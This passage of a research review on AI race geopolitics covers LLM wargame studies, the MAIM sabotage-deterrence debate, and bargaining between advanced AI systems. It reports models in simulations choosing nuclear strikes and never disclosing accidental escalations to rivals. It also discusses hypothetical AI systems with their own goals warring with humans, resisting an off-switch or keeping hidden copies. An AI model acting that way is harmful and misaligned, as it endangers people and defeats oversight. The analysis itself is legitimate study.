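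Leaders were poor at predicting this. In one game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points in the eleventh of 12 turns and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. The leaders in these games knew exactly how far ahead they were, but they wrongly assumed that a follower with nothing left to lose would keep behaving as it had before.

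The lead also changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and a side that was at least half a point behind improved its position in 57 of 108 turns. Payne reports eight comeback victories in one place and 12 in another, so it is unclear how often a losing side went on to win.

None of the language models ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. In Fearon's bargaining model, a side that is bound to lose is better off giving up most of the prize than fighting. But under Payne's rules, whichever side escalates further gains territory and no negotiated settlement can end a game, so a model that conceded would only have lost faster. The rules may also help to explain why at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

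The scenario about an imminent first strike comes closest to the pre-emptive strike game. Its briefing warns each side that the other is preparing to launch and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. In another game, against Gemini, Claude noticed that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, began by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won.

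Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more violent, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival about one, even though the instructions invited it to consider doing so. The rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and this kind of misreading is enough to drive Schelling's spiral of false alarms. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident escalated a lesser action.

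Payne reports that models in every game about a rising and a declining power argued for acting before an opportunity closed. This is weak evidence that they arrived at preventive logic themselves, because the briefing told the rising power that this was its moment and warned the declining one that backing down would set off challenges around the world. The effect of deadlines is also hard to interpret, because they came only with certain scenarios, including one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government. Higher stakes may therefore account for part of GPT-5.2's change, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes.

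### One move left

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied a player's standing more directly. Nine models advised Alpha, the only nuclear power in a two-nation contest over a fictional resource. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds and let the model choose only in the tenth and last. A nuclear launch would destroy the other nation, Beta, and win the game with no risk of retaliation. Alpha was behind (10 percent of the resource to Beta's 55), level (30 percent each) or ahead (55 percent to Beta's 10). Each model faced each position 30 times in each of four languages. These are the percentages of English runs in which each model launched.

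| | Behind | Level | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Four models launched clearly less often when Alpha was ahead than when it was behind. Another four launched every time Alpha was ahead, although it had already won. One of these four was GPT-5.2, which had been very restrained in Payne's games without deadlines. Touchent's game always has a deadline, because the model chooses the last move, and it also removes the danger of retaliation.

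The results in the table may reflect how useful an attack is to Alpha, with the lead itself having no effect, so they don't show that a lead makes models peaceful. Alpha needs to launch to win only when it is behind. The history of the contest and the two nations' latest statements also differ between the positions. And a leading Alpha has no motive for a preventive attack, because a summit is about to freeze the outcome permanently, after which it cannot be overtaken.

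Changes unrelated to the contest had equally large effects. When ahead, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When level, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to do all reasoning in English, Sonnet's launch rate when ahead rose from 40 to 93 percent, the same as its rate when level without the instruction.

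### The same models under different rules

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose among fixed courses of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each model every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. No model chose to use them in more than 2 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2, which took part in all three experiments, launched in every English run of Touchent's game and used nuclear weapons in every game it played with a deadline in Payne's experiment, but almost never used them in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. In those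 scenarios, the side that escalates further wins no territory for it, and the model is not told that it must win. The rules of a simulation can evidently matter more than any fixed tendency of the model, so it is risky to use any of these simulations to predict how a model would advise a real government.

In another 25 scenarios, the models chose how strongly a state should intervene against a foreign nuclear programme, the closest these studies come to an attack on a rival's AI project. Every model chose moderate intervention most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the most forceful option least often, less than 1 percent of the time, and DeepSeek chose it most often, 9 percent of the time. All the prompts included a sentence about a threat to the state's survival, so it is unclear whether the models would have chosen milder options without it.

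Jensen and colleagues tested such a sentence in the escalation scenarios, paired with one that raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together the two sentences increased the share of nuclear threats and uses by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Which country the models advised made a larger difference. Averaged over all the models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Models may recommend more desperate measures to weaker states, or they may follow what they have learned about each country's doctrine. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because North Korea differs from the United States in much more than strength.

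When a model was asked each question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. The patterns in Payne's 21 games could easily change if Payne ran them again. Payne also expected newer models to replace the three in the study soon, and they have.

### An experiment on believed leads

None of these studies changes only what a player believes about its own lead. Payne's models are given the true score, Touchent changes the score itself, and the laboratory games change real power, fear or trust. *War or peace?*, by Jing, Gries and colleagues, comes closer in method because it uses the pre-emptive strike game to study how people's perceptions of interdependence between great powers affect defensive attacks. A similar experiment could vary what a player believes about its lead.

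Suppose two people race to finish a project over ten rounds. In each round they can work carefully or quickly, offer to share the prize, or pay to sabotage the other's project. A computer puts one of them ahead at random and sends each a private report of who is leading. Both know that a report is right four times out of five, so a player told "you are ahead" should put the chance at 80 percent. One in five of the players who are behind will get that report by chance, and the experimenter can compare their first moves with those of the other players who are behind. The two groups have the same position, prize and deadline, so any difference must come from their beliefs about who is ahead. The experimenter doesn't have to lie to anyone to create those beliefs.

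Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that a player who wrongly thinks it is ahead will be more careful, but Burdette and Demelash's analysis implies that it will also be readier to attack if it expects the other side to catch up. An experimenter could test this by telling half the players that the leader keeps its advantage and the other half that the advantage will soon disappear. Another version could show both players the same report, to test whether the follower becomes more reckless when both sides believe in the lead.

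Testing the effects of believing oneself first and of believing oneself alone would require separate versions of the game. In one, players would receive uncertain reports about whether anyone had already finished a project like theirs. In the other, they would be told the probability that a third player existed who could punish an attack, and this probability would vary from game to game.

With language models, the experimenter could keep the history of the contest fixed and change only the sentence about who is ahead. The prompts would need to run many times, in several languages and with the options in random order. It would also help to ask each model to estimate its chance of being ahead, but only in half the runs, because the question might itself change the decision. Touchent's instruction to reason in English more than doubled one model's launch rate.

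## How should a leader and its rivals deter or reassure each other?

A government that fears coming second could race to build AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI could be built soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

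To illustrate the view of those who support racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each of two states a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument for racing assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the state's own. If the rival would race only in response, a state gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so holding back is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list ways a race could end in catastrophe, including a takeover by AI that its makers can't control, misuse by whoever does control it, and preventive war. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others.

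Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. Much therefore depends on whether a state can change what its opponent does. Researchers have proposed doing this by threatening sabotage, by making it less disastrous to come second, or by having the leader limit its own freedom to act.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from trying to create superintelligence. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it, because an uncontrolled system could harm everyone and a controlled one could let its owner dominate. The RAND researcher Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the proposal's central claim, that "superpowers will not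 accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

The follower would escalate in steps, starting with spies watching the leading project and military hackers looking for ways into its data centres. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM in AI Frontiers, note that this is part of those agencies' job even when little is at stake. If the leader pressed on, the follower would start to do damage. Oscar Delaney's essay for IAPS ranks the options from mildest to most severe. It starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, then moves to covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, and conventional missile strikes. The most severe options are nuclear attacks, including detonations high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Delaney thinks China is far less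 likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could survive a first strike and still destroy the other. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM attacks before its rival has an AI it could use. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat of sabotage deters a state even if it would not know who the saboteur was, because it still risks losing its project. Mazarr objects that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

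The threat works only if the follower knows that it is behind and knows roughly what the leader is doing. The follower must also be able to reach the leader's project, and the leader must believe that the follower can and will carry out the threat.

Even then, sabotage may be too mild a punishment to deter the leader. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, note that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose finishing the project is worth 10 to the leader, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Halting is worth 0 and pressing on is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the leader presses on. The threat deters it only if the leader would lose more than 2.5 on top of the project when sabotage succeeds.

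Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined leader would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings and minor sabotage, it would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. This could supply the missing penalty, but the final deterrent would then be something worse than sabotage. A rival unwilling to go that far may only delay the leader.

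A state that wants to stop a rival's AI development may also be unable to do so without risking nuclear war. Mazarr, restating objections from his article with Rehman and Mueller, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough, because a powerful state could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. Delaney counts attacks as effective if they delay American AI by six months, which might take far fewer strikes. But a government that expected to lose everything would want a longer delay.

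### Red lines, visibility and speed

A state that threatens a rival has to make clear what the rival must not do. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with established conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, as Delaney notes, but AI development has no equivalent. A leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step gave its rival a reason to act.

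Hendrycks and Khoja name a red line, which they call intelligence recursion. A state would cross it by letting a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They argue that deterrence doesn't always need a precise threshold, though they agree that one as vague as "AGI" would be useless. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down but are probably more careful as a result.

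In both examples, the act that might bring a response, a blackout or an intruding aircraft, is obvious to everyone. But a company might hand its research over to AI systems without any visible change to its data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress would be harder for states than the paper proposing MAIM acknowledges. Mazarr fears that each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might start a war over a misreading.

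Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They doubt governments would quickly accept such measures without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could provide one.

They are right that a poorly informed follower is dangerous under any policy. But a leader that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work, while MAIM requires it to keep that work visible to rivals. Delaney argues that a supporter of MAIM should recommend that the leader build its data centres far from other important infrastructure, so that a rival could destroy them with less loss of life, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in. The leader would have to leave its most valuable project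 exposed on purpose, and a rival that could see into the project might also be able to steal from it.

Mazarr notes that a leader that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks recursion might take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if waiting for recursion proved too late.

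MAIM works best when recursive self-improvement happens at a moderate speed. If it is slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to justify sabotage, and if it is very fast, nobody can stop it in time. Delaney describes the same trade-off and expects a transition lasting months to years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond.

Delaney also estimates that the whole sequence has about a 25 percent chance of happening, based on multiplying three probabilities. The first is a roughly 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The third is a 60 percent chance that the United States will respond to such attacks by backing down rather than risking a world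 war.

That figure may understate how effective the threat of sabotage is. If the threat stopped the United States from racing, China would have no need to attack, yet under Delaney's definition this would count as a failure. The outcome would also depend on what China offered in return. If it sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably retaliate. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to accept a joint slowdown.

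### Making second place survivable

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts with the belief that drives the race, that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. The priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

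In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, resilience could reduce the incentive to race. In the earlier example, a country that accelerated alone gained 2.4, because reaching AGI first was worth 8 more than reaching it second. If better defences halved that difference, it would gain only 1.2. Suppose that accelerating would also cause an expected harm of 2. Without the defences, each country would accelerate whatever the other did, but with them, each would do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to.

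Resilience could also weaken the motive for a preventive attack. In the worked example of a preventive war, a follower would do better to accept a deal than to attack if its own defences kept the leader's chance of victory below about 0.77.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind, and would gather better intelligence on foreign progress. It would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that a surprise attack could not cripple it. It would also prepare essential services and the public to cope with disruption. The American and Chinese governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Another RAND paper would also involve firms, local governments and individuals in building resilience, and draws on the experience of civil defence and of preparing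 for terrorism after September 11, 2001.

A state can follow this advice without knowing who is ahead, but the advice assumes that a lead turns into power slowly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Like Fearon, he expects a delay before breakthroughs bring practical advantages. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

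Hendrycks and Khoja expect something much more abrupt. They think a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, so its rivals would always be defending against its previous weapon. Mazarr answers that a state needs only to preserve its ability to retaliate, by whatever means survive. Like Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation, this offers little to countries without well-protected forces.

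Protecting data centres can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose the leader in the worked example hardened its projects enough to cut the follower's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.35. Attacking would then be worth (0.35 − 0.1) × 10 = 2.5 to the follower, less than the 2.8 it could get by waiting. But the work would take time, and a follower that saw it under way might attack before its chance of winning fell. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would cause panic. Mazarr would combine the defences with openness and promises of restraint, though he admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. A leader would run less risk if it built its defences before anyone expected a breakthrough.

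### Promising not to use the lead

A leader could instead keep its lead and give up one use of it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival as states. They think this would serve the United States' own interests, because a war with a near-equal would do it extreme harm even if it won, and avoiding that war is worth giving up the ability to trample anyone. They note that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

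They identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a promise made under today's constraints may mean little once AI has removed them. A fine that would hurt now could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The type shift problem is that intentions can change. A president who sincerely wants restraint may leave office, or may want something else once domination is within reach.

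States usually make promises credible by accepting costs. Patell and Guest sort these costs into four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the leader pays only if it breaks its promise | Staking its reputation on a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now | No | Spending money to mobilise troops |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
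| Reducible | Now | Yes, the leader recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Placing assets with a third party |

Their formal model shows why most of these costs fail to reassure a follower, which must decide whether to fight now without knowing whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. Suppose trampling the follower would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. After a sunk cost of 20, an aggressive leader still prefers to trample the follower, because it ends up with 80 if it does and −20 if it doesn't. It will therefore incur the cost to avoid a war that would take away this opportunity. Both kinds of leader incur the cost, so the follower learns nothing about which kind it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

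A leader that ties its hands incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If attacking were worth 100 to an aggressive leader, a penalty of 20 would still leave it with a gain of 80, but a penalty of 100 would remove its reason to attack. The follower still couldn't tell which kind of leader it faced, but it wouldn't need to, because even an aggressive leader would have no reason to attack. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a state that no longer needed them.

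In one variation of the model, an aggressive leader reveals itself by refusing to make the promise, because it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use. If the leader would lose 10 by fighting now, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 110. The leader would also have to consider leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as the war.

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising because these costs do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to capture them first, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Choosing how many chips to put abroad is also hard, because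 few governments would agree to put enough there for their loss to outweigh the gains from world domination.

### Making conquest impossible

Patell and Guest also consider measures that would remove the option of trampling, which they call foreclosure guarantees. A developer could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would have to confirm that every advanced system it knew about had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. Even a system with these limits might contribute to inventions that the military could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. A technique that made the behaviour of every later generation permanent would remove that last danger, but would make mistakes hard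 to correct and could let someone lock in malicious principles.

A leader could also build limits into its weapons. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its owner would have an incentive to trick it into detecting an attack, and its enemy to trick it into missing one. A weapon that shut down inside a rival's borders would be easier to verify, because it would only have to detect its own location. Either kind would have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, or the leader could attack with its other weapons.

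Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Delaney also doubts that a promise could bind a state with a decisive advantage, but adds that such a state might not want to attack. Even if the United States had enough power to win, a conflict with China could divert resources from rapid economic growth, or put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

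Patell and Guest agree that restraint would probably not reassure an adversary that was sure both that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that it wanted to misuse it. But real adversaries are likely to doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it to dominate them. The leader then only has to keep the overall danger low enough that adversaries prefer living with it to going to war.

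Suppose the follower would lose 30 units from a war now, and 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage and misused it. It will attack if it puts the chance of both happening above 30 percent. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the leader must convince it that the chance of misuse is below 30 percent. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at only 36 percent, it will attack only if it puts the chance of misuse above about 83 percent. Reassurance is also easier if the follower expects to catch up, because the leader's promise then has to last only until that happens.

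A dramatic breakthrough would have the opposite effect. If it removed the follower's doubts about the leader's technology, the follower would tolerate only a 30 percent chance of misuse, down from 83 percent, even though the leader's intentions had not changed. A leader therefore has reason to make itself credible before it succeeds.

Some steps need no new technology. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. The wording would matter. For example, a 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, so it might not have covered a brief attack by autonomous weapons. New rules for secret weapons programmes could also alarm rivals, who might take them as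 a sign that AI-designed weapons were coming.

Restraint by the US government might not be enough if rivals also feared American companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers, in reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A pledge that excluded private laboratories would probably not reassure people who saw them this way.

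Talks between governments can support all these measures, but private promises prove little by themselves because a government can make them without intending to keep them. Regular talks are more useful for finding out whether a rival believes the leader's assurances and whether it is considering an attack. They also help with the type shift problem, because each new set of officials can give the other side fresh evidence of its intentions.

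### If the leader is wrong about its lead

A state may believe it is ahead when its rival secretly has a better system. Under MAIM, that state would prepare to be sabotaged. It would leave its own data centres exposed and see little reason to threaten anyone else's, so the real leader would face no threat from it. If the rival also wrongly thought it was behind, it might sabotage a project that posed no danger. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want would reveal the error only if they covered the secret project.

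If a state wrongly believes it is ahead, its restraint would not bind the actual leader. Public promises would do the mistaken state little harm, since it would never gain the advantage it had promised not to misuse. But if it removed militarily useful abilities from its AI systems or put its chips under foreign control, it could fall further behind. Its promises might also mislead other countries, because pledging not to abuse overwhelming power implies that it expects to have that power. A joint pledge would be safer for a state unsure of its position, because the pledge would bind whichever side turned out to be ahead. Patell and Guest leave the design of such agreements to later research.

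Resilience depends least on judging correctly who is ahead, because the same defences are useful to a state whether it is ahead or behind. But a government that is sure of its lead may see no need to prepare for being behind. According to Mazarr, American officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there.

A government that thought it had no rivals would see nobody to threaten or reassure. It might still strengthen its power grid and hospitals against accidents and terrorists, and some of that work would help if an undetected rival appeared.

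## Would advanced AI systems fight one another or settle?

So far, people have decided whether to race, bargain or attack. Advanced AI systems might one day make these decisions themselves, if they had goals of their own and enough resources to defend. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, and which can anticipate an opponent's choices and have roughly human-level power. The limit on power matters because a much weaker system poses little danger, while a much stronger one would lose almost nothing by fighting and so has no need to bargain.

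Goldstein thinks such systems could gradually form something like a government, starting with strikes and moving on to shared research funds, mutual protection and taxes. Even without one, loosely coordinated systems might wage a guerrilla war inside a weak state, as human rebels do.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) that AGIs will avoid conflict unless either no outcome exists that all of them would prefer to fighting, or they are capable of fighting a damaging war but not of avoiding one.

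*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could help rivals settle but could also make their conflicts worse. AI could search through more possible settlements, monitor agreements and mediate. But people may adopt it to gain an advantage over their competitors, and conflicts between their AI agents could then be faster and larger. Better reasoning may also bring harder disputes, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

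### Which causes of war would remain?

Rivals may fight because they disagree about who would win, and Goldstein expects AI to make such disagreements worse. A model's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor predictor of whether it would win a war, and nobody has fought a war of this kind before. Engineers cannot read a neural network's plans, and its behaviour may change in unfamiliar conditions. People and AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who see AI as a docile tool may be certain they would win and may not think AI is something they can bargain with.

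Two AI systems might have less trouble. Copies of the same model would analyse evidence in much the same way, and each could learn about the other's abilities by testing itself. Systems from rival laboratories would know less about each other.

AI also makes sudden shifts in power more likely. Systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and they may speed up their own improvement. Goldstein, like Powell, considers fast shifts especially dangerous. An AI system's off-switch and its right to improve itself would be hard to bargain over, because whichever side gave way would be weaker in the next negotiation.

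Once a war starts, the two sides may fail to limit it. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies gain some of this confidence from lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in exchange for it sparing ours, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Two AI systems would both have data centres and power supplies to protect, so they might find it easier to limit a war with each other than a war with people.

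Goldstein recommends AI systems that reason more like people, and perhaps a territory for them, such as Antarctica, so that a war could have borders. The paper also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they find it harder to combine against people. But those differences would also make it harder for the systems to predict one another, which could make war between them more likely.

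### Reading a rival's code

A computer program could show a rival the code that will make its decisions, whereas a government cannot prove what it intends to do. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of a binding conditional choice to Schelling in 1956. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

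In the racing game of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4. Suppose both sides submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. Both then hold back and get 3. If one side submitted a different program, the other side's program would race, and the side that switched would get at most 2. The two sides can therefore cooperate even if they play only once, don't trust each other and have no court to enforce an agreement.

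This works only if each side knows how strong the other is and what the game is worth to it. In the earlier example, A and B could not reach a deal because B's weapon was secret, so A did not know how strong B was. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) addresses this problem of private information with a device that lets an agent reveal what it knows on certain conditions.

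With conditional disclosure, B's program would reveal the weapon only to a program that bound A to settle at the true odds and not to exploit the secret. If A's true chance of winning is 0.3 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both do better by settling on any share for A between 0.2 and 0.4. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such programs make efficient agreements possible without a mediator. They call an agreement efficient if, even when all secrets are known, no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

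They call this a model of ideal cooperation, and real systems could fall well short of it. A rival could inspect every number in a neural network and still not know what the network would do. It would also need proof that this network was in charge and that no hidden copy had different orders. Some secrets are dangerous to reveal even if the other side promises not to act on them. If a rival told A about a flaw in A's defences, A could repair it unless its code prevented it from doing so.

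*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, such as an agreement to take particular actions. These commitments don't require anyone to read code in advance, but they deter cheating only if the victim can still punish the cheater, which would be impossible after a decisive defeat.

### Merging two goals

Two systems could also hand their resources to a joint successor that pursued both their goals, weighting each system's goal by that system's strength. Suppose A and B together have 100 units, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 20 units. By fighting, A could expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units and B could expect 32. Both would do better with a successor that spent 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's.

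A merger could do even better if some projects served both goals. If each unit spent on a shared project were worth 0.7 to A and 0.7 to B, spending all 100 units this way would give each 70.

The successor's goal would need careful wording. Suppose no shared project exists, and the successor maximises 0.6 times A's result plus 0.4 times B's. Each unit spent on A's goal counts for more than a unit spent on B's, so the successor spends everything on A's goal. B gets nothing and would rather have fought. If the successor instead raises A's result to the power 0.6 and B's to the power 0.4, then maximises the product of the two, it splits the resources 60 to 40.

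A merger could solve a commitment problem that promises alone cannot solve. In the worked example of preventive war, the follower would have stayed peaceful if the leader could have guaranteed it another 1.2 from later years. A successor built to respect the follower's share could provide that guarantee. The handover would still be dangerous, because each system would have to give up control without being sure that the other had not kept a copy of itself in reserve. If neither system cared about people, nothing in their agreement would protect us.

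### When fighting is part of the goal

All these methods depend on both sides wanting to avoid the damage from a war. A spiteful system might welcome that damage, because it values a rival's losses for their own sake.

In the first bargaining example, both sides preferred peace if A's share was between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose each side counts a loss to its rival as half as good as an equal gain for itself. The range of acceptable shares shrinks to between about 0.57 and 0.63. If each values its rival's loss as much as its own gain, the range disappears. Greater intelligence or complete openness would not help then, because there would be no deal that both sides preferred to fighting.

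Training could conceivably produce such goals, for instance if it rewarded a system only for beating its opponents. The players in Abbink and de Haan's experiment attacked out of fear rather than pure spite, but this is weak evidence about systems that acquire their goals differently.

### The race to commit

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause a war. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In one version, each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for −9.

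Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems which choose actions purely for their consequences could be tempted to commit early whenever they bargain. Each gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitments. If both commit this way and neither will yield, they end up in conflict.

Suppose a system can commit now or wait. If it waits and finds that its rival has committed, it swerves and gets 1. If neither has committed, both swerve and get 3. If it commits, it gets 5 if the rival has not yet committed and −9 if it has. The system therefore does better by committing if it thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that its rival already has. A system confident of being first will commit, and if both are wrongly confident, they will crash.

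In this race, what each system knows matters more than when it commits. Kokotajlo points out that a system can commit years after its rival and still be first in the relevant sense, if the later system has not yet learned about the rival and the rival can still adapt.

Even commitments that are not aggressive can lead to a fight. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different rules for what counts as a fair demand. Suppose A could use a whole prize but B could use only half. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is two thirds of the prize for A and one third for B. If A is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands two thirds and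 B demands half, which together exceed the prize. Each regards the other as a bully, so their commitments require them to fight.

One objection is that an advanced system would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early could make a system act before it had thought enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out such devastating threats. But AI systems may be able to make binding threats by changing their code, and some may be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is serious, but thinks it deserves attention because so much is at stake.

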